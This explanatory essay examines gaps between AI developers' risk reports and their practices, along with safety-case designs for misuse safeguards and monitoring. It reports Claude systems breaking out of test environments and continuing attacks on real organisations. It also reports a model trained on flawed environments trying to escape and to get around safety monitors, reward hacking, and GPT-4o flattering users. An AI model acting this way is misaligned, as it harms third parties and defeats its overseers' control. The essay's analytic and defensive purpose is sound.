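Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its risk report or record where they differ. It can only record differences that somebody has noticed, and in 2026 the company disclosed several that it had missed for months. Some gaps are *honest omissions*, in which the people who wrote the risk report did not know that an assumption was false. Others come from *drift*, in which many small changes made a true assumption false without anyone deciding to abandon it. A gap can also be a *motivated choice*, in which somebody knowingly left it open, or avoided finding out about it, because closing it would have been burdensome.

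Motive is the hardest of these for outsiders to establish. Economists could partly infer what German banks believed from the interest rates they charged, but an AI developer publishes no comparable figure to check against its risk report. Most of the evidence below comes from the developers themselves.

### An access route missing from the risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic aimed to assess its activities as a whole. It relied heavily on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, to stop people from using its systems to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Some users have legitimate reasons to work without these classifiers, and Anthropic listed manual vetting of such users among its safeguards.

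In August the company disclosed that a much larger group of people had been working without the filters. AI developers pay contractors, often through outside vendors, to talk to their systems and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human-feedback platforms used for this work from May 2025, when the company first deployed systems with the classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

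The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even low-level attackers. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

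The misuse example from the first section shows how much one forgotten access route can matter. Suppose that 5% of the 200 yearly attempts, or 10, go through a route without safeguards, where every attempt gets the system's help. The other 190 face safeguards that let 2% through. The estimate becomes

10 × 0.005 + 190 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069

added incidents a year, which is over the tolerated 0.05. The red team's 2% is still correct for the routes it tested. The total passes the limit once about 3% of attempts use the open route, so the author of the safety case needs to know about quite small routes.

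Monitoring would not reveal the problem either. The monitoring team in the example raises the alarm if it finds more than 10 bypasses a year. About 14 attempts now get the system's help, but 10 of them use the open route and leave no record, so the team can find at most the other 3.8.

Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts and have an AI system, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the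 real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about an attacker posing as a red-teamer, the route Anthropic itself described. If staff drew the sample of 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, and 35 of the 378 were real misuse, they would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of drawing none of the 35. They would also have missed any conversation that Claude failed to flag.

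In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known weapons from "very low but not negligible" to low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new rating as low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also said that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered, which is a reason to raise a risk estimate even after staff have closed the gap they found.

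The omission appears to have been honest. The setting was wrong from the first day, so the gap did not come from a later change. Anthropic also disclosed the gap and corrected its own published rating, and it would have had little reason to do either if it were trying to hide the problem. But this is the company's account, and the outside reviews of its risk reports dealt with other sections. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's argument about automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the August report as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Reviewers who have only the report can test its reasoning,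 but they are unlikely to discover an access route that it mistakenly leaves out.

The same platforms had a second problem. In April 2026, after a tip from outside, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used AI systems outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable systems, without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and says the contractors took no customer data or copies of the trained networks. Because the contractors deliberately broke the access rules, a complete list of official access routes would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

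### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers often test AI systems without their usual safeguards to measure everything a system can do. To test hacking skill, they put the system in an artificial network and ask it to break into an invented target. As Anthropic wrote, this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Isolation replaces the missing safeguards, so any claim that the test is safe assumes that the isolation works.

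That assumption failed at two companies in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI systems had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

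Anthropic had told Claude in each test that it had no internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left a connection open without either firm knowing. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic could not reach the third at first.

The two companies' assumptions failed in different ways. Anthropic could have discovered the open connection by checking the environment before the tests began. OpenAI's environment was isolated against every escape method its engineers knew, so a routine check might have passed it. A developer can find that kind of weakness only by letting a capable AI system or a skilled attacker try to escape under close supervision. Anthropic now asks its partners to do this before they start an evaluation.

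Anthropic also took three months to notice its own incidents, and did so only after another company's disclosure. In August it said that it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is unlikely to include very rare events. If staff had read 1 run in 20, chosen at random, they would have had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. The August report's argument about misalignment relies partly on monitoring to catch an AI system that behaves dangerously. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi asks how the company can be sure that it would notice such behavior, given that it missed the intrusions for months.

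Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its outside cyber evaluations and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Partners must now verify isolation before each evaluation, phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid statements about the environment that may turn out to be false.

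On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup and not in Claude's aims. On 31 August, it revised this explanation, attributing the incidents to poor operational security and two problems in Claude's behaviour: motivated reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. One Claude system had continued its attacks after recognising that the target was real. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute had also reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test where it had deliberately been given internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain every case.

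The diagnosis determines which risk model the company has to revise. If the only fault is an open connection, engineers close it and the estimate of risk from misalignment can stay the same, but that estimate may be too low if Claude also behaved recklessly. The explanation has also become politically sensitive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) lists complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, including the claim that Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress and later walked this back.

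The August risk report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had found its three incidents. The company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low", citing recent disclosures about cyber evaluations. It added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The published rating therefore differed from the argument, because senior people had allowed for uncertainty that the argument left out. This kind of adjustment is legitimate, and here it made the rating more cautious. But Anthropic described the adjustment only in words, so nobody can tell when the company could remove it.

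The evidence again suggests an honest omission of the central fact, that the connection was open. But Anthropic did choose to rely on one layer of defence and to read only samples, and neither of its accounts shows whether cost, speed or misplaced confidence led to that choice.

### Checks that fell behind

A safety procedure can stay the same while the developer's workload outgrows it. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its systems on tasks in *training environments*, some of which have flaws that let a system earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic has found that such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, so it screened all environments automatically and had a person decide what to do about the flagged ones.

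By the spring of 2026, the review procedure was still in place, but the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flawed ones were accumulating faster than staff could filter or fix them. To illustrate with invented figures, if the software flags 150 environments a week and staff can resolve only 100, the backlog reaches 500 after ten weeks. A safety case that cites the review still describes the procedure accurately, but it increasingly overstates what the review achieves.

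Anthropic noticed this itself, and in April it froze all changes to the environments used for its main training runs for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. But under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

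To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this version tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' computers. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic's released systems did not behave as badly in the same cyber simulations. Because the experiment concentrated 80 bad environments, it cannot show how much harm a smaller share did in ordinary training, but Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the July incidents.

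This is the clearest case of drift among the gaps disclosed in 2026. Nobody decided that environments no longer needed proper review, and no single new environment overwhelmed the staff. A developer could watch for the problem by tracking the number of unresolved warnings and stating in its safety case how many would make the argument fail.

### A release decided by the wrong measure

Decision-makers can also follow a measure that rewards the harm they want to avoid. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main AI system behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the system sycophantic. The updated system flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its published specification, OpenAI had already instructed its systems not to be sycophantic.

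In its own account that May, OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the system's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the favourable results, and later concluded that this had been a mistake.

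User approval is a particularly poor check on sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose 100 people compare two versions of a model, and 56 prefer the new one. If 10 of those 56 preferred it only because it praised their bad plans, the old version would have won 54 to 46 without the flattery. Asking more users would make the 56% figure more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

OpenAI revised its decision model, committing to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the numerical results looked good. If it had done so earlier, the testers' impression might have stopped the release.

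The people who approved the update had heard a warning, so this gap was not purely an omission. They gave more weight to figures than to a vague impression, which is an easy mistake with any product. A company also has a commercial interest in a version users like, but OpenAI's account gives no evidence that this interest led it to ignore a danger it had recognised.

### Thresholds reworded as systems approached them

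The last way a gap can arise is that the developer changes the standard instead of the system. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic reworded two of its capability thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The weapons threshold had covered AI systems that could "significantly help" attackers. The new wording covers systems that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

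In February, Anthropic judged that its most capable system could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it said that its systems might significantly help the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have met the threshold or come close to it.

More specific wording is reasonable because "significantly help" has no obvious boundary. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a system that saves an expert some reading meets that standard. They can test more directly whether a system replaces an expert whom an attacker could not otherwise recruit. But the new wording leaves out some dangerous cases. If an AI system doubles the chance of success for a team that already has all the specialists it needs, it helps significantly without substituting for anyone. thezvi accepts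 substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

His broader objection is that a threshold no longer constrains the decision if the developer rewrites it when a system is about to reach it. He expects that developers under pressure to release a system will find reasons why a particular crossing should not count, so he wants them to sometimes honour a threshold even when they have come to think it foolish. He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event, but he does not want to ban changes, because a company that could never relax a rule would avoid setting strict ones.

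With a written-out risk model, outsiders could tell a justified change from a convenient one. Suppose that the red team gets past a new system's safeguards in 8% of attempts, which is over the release committee's 5%, and somebody proposes raising the threshold. If a new trial has shown that the system adds only 0.3 percentage points to a criminal's chance of success instead of 0.5, the threshold becomes

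0.05 / (200 × 0.003) = 0.083,

or about 8.3%, and the system passes without any change in the tolerated risk. If none of the inputs has changed, allowing 8% means tolerating 0.08 added incidents a year instead of 0.05. The committee may have reasons to accept more risk, but it should then defend that decision openly and not present it as a better measurement.

Anthropic's change is harder to check in this way because it altered the definition of the danger, and no published figure connects either wording to a level of risk. However, Anthropic discusses both changes in the August report, so readers can compare the two wordings.

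Anthropic's systems became more helpful to attackers in the same six months that it moved the threshold, which fits a motivated choice. It also fits a developer that learned from more capable systems that its old wording was too vague. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated research and announced in November that it had met it, which counts somewhat against a motivated choice. thezvi also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about which systems to release, and expects them to treat an obviously dangerous system as over a threshold even if it technically is not. If he is right, the decision depends on the judgement of the people in charge, and outsiders can learn less about it from the written threshold than it appears.

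### Weaknesses known before publication

In one case, Anthropic learned of weaknesses in its report before publishing it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After a 24-minute review, Claude called the section candid and largely faithful. It also noted its conflict of interest as a Claude system reviewing an assessment of Claude systems. According to Clubic, Claude found no statement it believed the authors knew to be false.

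It did find a passage that it considered more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data. A system trained on a test may do well because of that exposure, so such a leak weakens any argument that relies on the result.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. It knowingly published the section with these weaknesses, and the only reason it gave was lack of time. It also published Claude's review alongside the section, which gave readers much of the information the section lacked. An outside reviewer with the same access would have been a better check, because Claude may have missed problems or judged Anthropic too kindly.

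Claude's third criticism was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an abstract version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so by publication.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy has to go deeper than particular rules or laws, to the companies' culture. His opinion carries weight because he was close to both the reports and the launches. But he was judging the companies' conduct in general, and showing that a particular release contradicted its safety report would take evidence about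 that release.

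## Can one risk model serve the safety case, release and monitoring?

The simplest remedy for such gaps would be one risk model for the safety case, the release committee and the monitoring team. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published design for one. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on the paper.

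They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A *novice* has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more expected harm than a tolerated amount, T. The purpose of connecting test results to a level of risk, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is to let a developer set thresholds for its safeguards and make transparent release decisions.

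### Measuring an attacker's effort

The calculation starts by measuring how long it takes to get help with harmful requests. Experts write a set of requests that represents the path to the harm, and keep it from the engineers who build the safeguards so that they can't tune the safeguards to the test. A red team then tries to get useful answers to the requests. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected system would give. This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent.

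Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to test the other safeguards. In the main test, the developer bans nobody but adds time to a red-teamer's score whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how much time a red-teamer loses to a ban, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use. The developer then combines all the curves and extends the trend beyond the hours tested.

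The result is conservative only if the red team does at least as well as real novices. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of beating safeguards, pay them well for success and give them no shares in the company. The red team can also take the requests in any order, which makes its task easier than a criminal's.

### From effort to yearly risk

The *uplift model* converts effort into risk. Uplift here means the harm that the AI system adds to what would happen without it. In each scenario, the expected yearly harm is

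R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year and D the damage from each success. The integral is the average chance of success: p(t) is the chance for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The uplift is R with the protected system minus R with no AI system. (The paper's formula for the scenario without AI contains the success curve of the unprotected system, evidently a slip, since its definitions include a separate curve for that scenario.)

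Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day to the unprotected system, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time the red team needed to get past the safeguards for that many requests. The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later:

p<sub>protected</sub>(r/Q + E(r)) = p<sub>unprotected</sub>(r/Q).

Novices who give up in the meantime never reach it.

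The next example takes Q = 3 from the paper, whose experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. The other figures are invented. There are 10 attempts a year, and each success counts as one incident. Getting a request past the safeguards takes the red team a third of a day, so 90 requests take 30 days without safeguards and 60 days with them.

| Days spent | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no AI | Chance, unprotected AI | Chance, protected AI |
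|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 30% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 120 | 10% | 0.9% | 6% | 2% |

The safeguards double the time needed, so the unprotected system's 0.5% moves from 30 days to 60, and its 2% from 60 days to 120. With the protected system, the expected number of incidents is

10 × (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.041

a year. Without any AI system it is 0.021, so the uplift is 0.02. The unprotected system would give 0.15 incidents and an uplift of about 0.13. If the developer tolerates 0.05, as in the first section, it may release the system with these safeguards but not without them.

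This calculation needs the distribution of delays, not just the average. Suppose half the red team gets past the safeguards without delay, while the other half needs two-thirds of a day for each request. The average is still a third of a day, but if half of all novices can also get past the safeguards without delay, they alone bring the uplift to about 0.065, which is over the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat E(r) as a distribution.

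### Which inputs are guesses

Only one of the seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year (a) | Expert estimate |
| Damage per success (D) | Expert estimate |
| How long novices persist (f) | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with no AI | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with the unprotected AI | Expert estimate, using capability tests |
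| Requests a day (Q) | Expert estimate, using capability tests |
| Time to get past safeguards (E) | Red-team measurement, with expert adjustments |

The experts' estimates can matter as much as the red team's measurement. If novices persist longer than the experts think, with 20% stopping after 30 days, 40% after 60 and 40% after 120, the uplift rises from 0.02 to 0.056. The developer would then exceed its limit even though the red team's result had not changed.

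According to Clymer and colleagues, the uplift model also rests on six simplifying assumptions, "some of which are false", but a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that novices make the same requests as they would to an unprotected system and spend longer on them. This can make safeguards look more effective than they are. If each request took a full day, the model would give a novice a 0.1% chance of success after 60 days, compared with 0.2% without any AI system. A real novice would stop using the assistant and go back to a search engine, so the developer should never let the protected curve fall below the curve for no AI.

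Another assumption is that attempts are independent. Touzet and colleagues criticise published risk estimates for neglecting dependencies, and an obvious one here is a public jailbreak that helps every attacker at once. Incidents can then cluster without changing the yearly average. One incident every 50 years and five together every 250 years both average 0.02 a year, but a society may be much less able to cope with five together.

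Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but that people should treat a safety case with caution if it is very sensitive to the model's details. Making every input pessimistic would reduce the danger of underestimating risk, but they warn that it could also lead to false alarms and needless costs for developers. Their method still shows which estimates experts disagree about. For example, two people who disagree about whether a risk is "very low" may find that they differ only on how long novices keep trying.

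### Using the same calculation after release

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the system only if the estimated risk is below T. After release, its red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks wherever novices might find them, for months if necessary. If the calculation predicts that risk will exceed T, the developer must, within a month, improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

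The alarm therefore depends on a forecast. A developer that needs a month to react must compare T with the highest risk it might face a month from now, pessimistically assuming that the safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues estimate this risk by simulation. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and a *universal jailbreak*, a method that removes the safeguards' protection for any request, appears on a chosen day. From then on the assistant behaves like the unprotected system, and the simulation counts how many more attempts succeed.

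Novices who have already started keep their progress. In the example above, someone who has spent 60 days with the protected system has a 0.5% chance of success, the same as after 30 days with the unprotected one. With the jailbreak, that person needs another 30 days to reach 2%, instead of another 60. Risk therefore rises over weeks rather than overnight. In the paper's example, risk takes three months to exceed T, so reacting within a month is fast enough.

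But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the month in the safety case starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. That leaves the developer about two months to notice it. A footnote describes the month as covering both noticing and responding, which is stricter. Anthropic took about three months to notice the intrusions in its own cyber tests, so a developer shouldn't take fast detection for granted.

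The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If it does, risk will reach the limit sooner. Some harms need only a few days of help. Clymer and colleagues accept that a developer probably could not respond to these fast enough, and leave them as an open problem. The developer can restrict access as a last resort only while it controls access, and their method covers only AI systems that people use through the developer's own service.

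### What the safety case adds

The safety case arranges these pieces under one main claim, that the assistant does not raise a class of risks above T. Below it are three supporting claims:

1. The assistant can raise these risks above T only by helping novices along the path that the experts modelled.
2. If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk along that path stays below T.
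3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

This meets the first grade of consistency, because the safety case, the release decision and the monitoring use the same calculation and the same limit. The rule for responding to new results is also part of the argument, so a developer that ignored a bad result would make its own safety case false. A bank's use test has a similar purpose, though here too somebody has to check that the developer follows the policy.

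The design would not have prevented every gap in the previous section. A red team that tests the public product learns nothing about a contractors' platform where the filters are off. The safety case includes the claim that the safeguards under test are a cautious stand-in for those in use. That claim would be false on such a platform, but the uplift calculation would not show this. The evidence for the third claim is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards, but in Anthropic's case an internal software setting removed them.

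The first claim is just as important, and its evidence is expert judgement of capability tests. If the assistant can also help skilled groups, or help novices commit a different crime, the uplift calculation leaves that harm out. The calculation can account for some changes in the outside world. For example, if hospitals or power companies improve their defences, the developer can lower the damage per success or the chance of success and recalculate the risk.

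### Safety cases that change with the system

An uplift model updates only the risk estimate in a safety case. A *dynamic safety case* allows the whole argument to be updated by connecting its claims to data from the system in use. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed this approach in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), with an example from aviation. Cârlan and colleagues applied it to frontier AI in December 2024.

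The connection is a *safety performance indicator*, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. It is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. Violating the threshold counts as evidence that the claim is false. Some indicators are *lagging*, such as the number of accidents, and others are *leading*, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. For the misuse safety case, a confirmed crime would be a lagging indicator, and a fall in the time the red team needs would be a leading one.

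In the simplest version, a violation marks the claim as invalid. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with degrees of confidence. The example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. In a driving simulator, a monitor checked the camera images ten at a time and recorded a violation for every image in which the software missed at least half of the nearby cones.

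The monitor splits a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r images that pass and s violations, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. Ten images without a violation give a belief of 0.83. If two of the ten are violations, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief rises from zero to 0.17.

If the developer added those ten results to the original count, the two violations would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.59%. Herd and colleagues therefore add a second step. When a violation occurs, it immediately moves some of the confidence in the claim from belief to disbelief, and periods without violations restore belief slowly. They chose to depart from standard probability theory in this way because a violation calls for a prompt response, while a lack of violations is only weak evidence of safety. In the simulation, belief fell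 after violations and then recovered slowly, as intended.

That shows the arithmetic works, but the simulator also supplied the monitor with the position of every cone. On a real road, a monitor often has no way to detect what the software missed. An AI developer that tries to count undetected misuse has the same difficulty.

Someone also has to act when a claim becomes doubtful. Herd and colleagues expect fleet operators and safety managers to restrict the function or add human oversight, engineers to retrain it, and auditors to review summaries periodically. To avoid constant reversals, they suggest acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set period. That is sensible for a noisy camera, but a developer that finds a universal jailbreak should respond immediately. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that evaluates claims automatically from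 such indicators but leaves the response to developers and operators. In the misuse safety case, the developer responds, but Clymer and colleagues do not specify who inside the company may restrict access against the wishes of the people who sell it.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a template for systems that change often. After each update, the developer has to show that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators remain within limits it declared in advance. They note that when a company builds a product on someone else's AI system, the supplier may update that system without notice, so the product's safety case can become outdated. Their one worked example, a government system that helps to assess bids for contracts, uses a different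 template, so, like the cone simulation, it gives no evidence of how a dynamic safety case would work for a chatbot with millions of users.

Developers' policies have been vague about when a safety case must change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer, apparently Google DeepMind, 23% for how it monitors its safeguards. The developer had said it may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary, without saying what would make it necessary.

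### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Risk managers distinguish *key risk indicators*, which track how large a danger is, from *key control indicators*, which track how well the safeguards against it work. Touzet and colleagues recommend developing both for AI, as part of risk models that developers keep updating. In the misuse example from the first section, the number of serious attempts a year is a key risk indicator, and the share that get past the safeguards is a key control indicator.

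If only one of them changes, the estimate reaches the tolerated 0.05 incidents at 500 attempts or at 5%, so a developer might set its alarms there. But if attempts rise to 350 and the share to 3.5%, the estimate is

350 × 0.035 × 0.005 = 0.061

a year, which is over the limit although neither alarm has gone off. Separate teams often watch separate indicators, so this could easily escape notice. To prevent it, the developer has to put both values into the risk model every time, or set the alarms low enough that both can be just below their thresholds at once. Alarms at 300 attempts and 3%, for example, would keep the estimate under 0.045 as long as both were quiet and the help each successful attacker gets from the system stayed the same.

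### What monitoring cannot show

A developer would need about 60 years without an incident to be 95% confident that incidents occur less often than 0.05 times a year, because e<sup>−0.05 × 60</sup> is about 0.05. A single incident would not be conclusive either, because in the example with novices, 0.021 of the expected 0.041 incidents a year would happen without any AI system. Investigators would have to find out whether the system had helped.

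The uplift method avoids part of this problem because, after release, it tracks how much effort the red team needs to jailbreak the model, not the number of crimes. A developer can therefore learn that its safeguards have weakened before anybody is hurt. But the red team can report only the jailbreaks it finds, so if a criminal group has a private one, the risk rises while the measured effort stays the same. Clymer and colleagues reduce this danger by paying outsiders who report jailbreaks and by having the developer buy those on sale to criminals, though neither measure helps with a jailbreak that its owner keeps secret.

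A year without detected misuse can mean that none happened or that monitoring missed it, so its value as evidence depends on how much misuse monitoring catches. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that nobody gets past the safeguards and that four attackers a year do, and then a year passes without a detection. If the monitoring team finds half of all bypasses, it would miss all four only 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so the probability that four attackers a year get through falls from 50% to about 6%. If the team finds only one bypass in ten, it would miss all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the probability falls only to about 40%.

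A dynamic safety case can hide this difference. If the developer counts each quiet day as a success in the formula from the cone example, belief in the claim reaches 365/367, or 99.5%, after a year, even if the monitor is switched off. The developer therefore has to measure how much misuse its monitoring detects, for example by having red-teamers attempt misuse without telling the monitoring team. This test measures how well the team detects methods the red-teamers know, and the team may do worse against other methods.

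### Misalignment has no comparable measurement

The uplift calculation has one solid input, the time that skilled people need to get past the safeguards. Red-teamers can stand in for criminals in measuring this because both are people who want answers from the system. When the danger is that the AI system itself has harmful aims, no human tester can stand in for the system. The system may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

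Clymer and colleagues have to rule this out even for misuse, since a system that pretended to be safe during the red team's tests would invalidate the measured effort. They consider it unlikely for two reasons: an AI system with aims of its own would probably have no interest in helping novices commit this particular crime, and the systems of the time did not appear able to pretend reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason does not apply to a safety case about misalignment, where the system's own aims are the danger. The second was a judgement about the systems of May 2025, so developers need to check it again for each more capable system.

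Google DeepMind's scheming safety case relies on tests too, but they measure whether the system can complete tasks that require stealth or awareness of its own situation. A low score suggests that the system could not cause serious harm covertly. It does not give a rate of attempts or a chance of success that a developer could multiply together. DeepMind also did not publish an analysis of the remaining risk with the safety case. Two of the outside reviewers tried to weigh the evidence more formally by estimating how much more likely each test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

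The reviewers also described a danger that estimating risk one system at a time would miss. An AI system in use today could weaken the developer's safety measures, deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later system could exploit the weakness. The first system might pass all its tests and cause no harm itself.

A misalignment safety case can guide monitoring even if it does not quantify the risk. The safety case depends on the system lacking certain abilities, but developers have commercial reasons to improve some of them, since a system that understands its situation is also more useful. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to specify which observed behaviour would invalidate it. If the monitoring team saw that behaviour, it would know that the argument for release no longer held, although it could not calculate how much the risk had risen.

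## How does fast-growing capability change the need for consistency?

A monitoring team learns that a safety case has failed when it observes something the case had ruled out. If AI systems improve at a roughly steady rate, a developer can also estimate in advance when its risk model will be out of date. Deployed systems improve because the developer replaces the trained network with a more capable one every few months and gives it new tools, but the developer may keep using the old risk estimate.

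### How long an estimate lasts

In the misuse example, 200 attempts a year, a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards and 0.5 percentage points of help from the AI system come to 0.02 added incidents a year. The developer tolerates 0.05. Suppose that each new version of the system helps criminals more, so that the 0.5 doubles every four months. This link between capability and risk is invented, like the other figures. After four months the help is 1 percentage point, and the risk is

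200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.04

added incidents a year. After eight months it is 0.08.

If the risk today is R and it doubles every d months, after t months it is R × 2<sup>t/d</sup>. It reaches the tolerated level T when 2<sup>t/d</sup> = T/R, so the time available is

t = d × log₂(T/R).

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the limit. Here T/R is 2.5 and log₂(2.5) is 1.32, so the risk would reach the limit after 4 × 1.32 = 5.3 months. At a six-monthly review, the developer would find that the risk had risen to 0.057 and had been over the limit for about three weeks. If the help doubled every 89 days, the risk would reach the limit after 118 days and be about 0.08 by the review.

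A wider safety margin makes the estimate last only a few months longer. If the developer halves the share of attempts that get past its safeguards, from 2% to 1%, the estimate lasts 9.3 months instead of 5.3. That gain is one doubling time, so the developer would have to halve the share again every four months to keep the risk at the same level.

The other factors can change too. If attempts double every year while the help doubles every four months, the total doubles every three months and the estimate lasts only four months. If attempts stay the same and the developer halves the leaks every year, the total doubles every six months and the estimate lasts about eight months. Safeguards can change fast. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two AI systems released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious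 request. But effort doesn't measure the share of attempts that succeed, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

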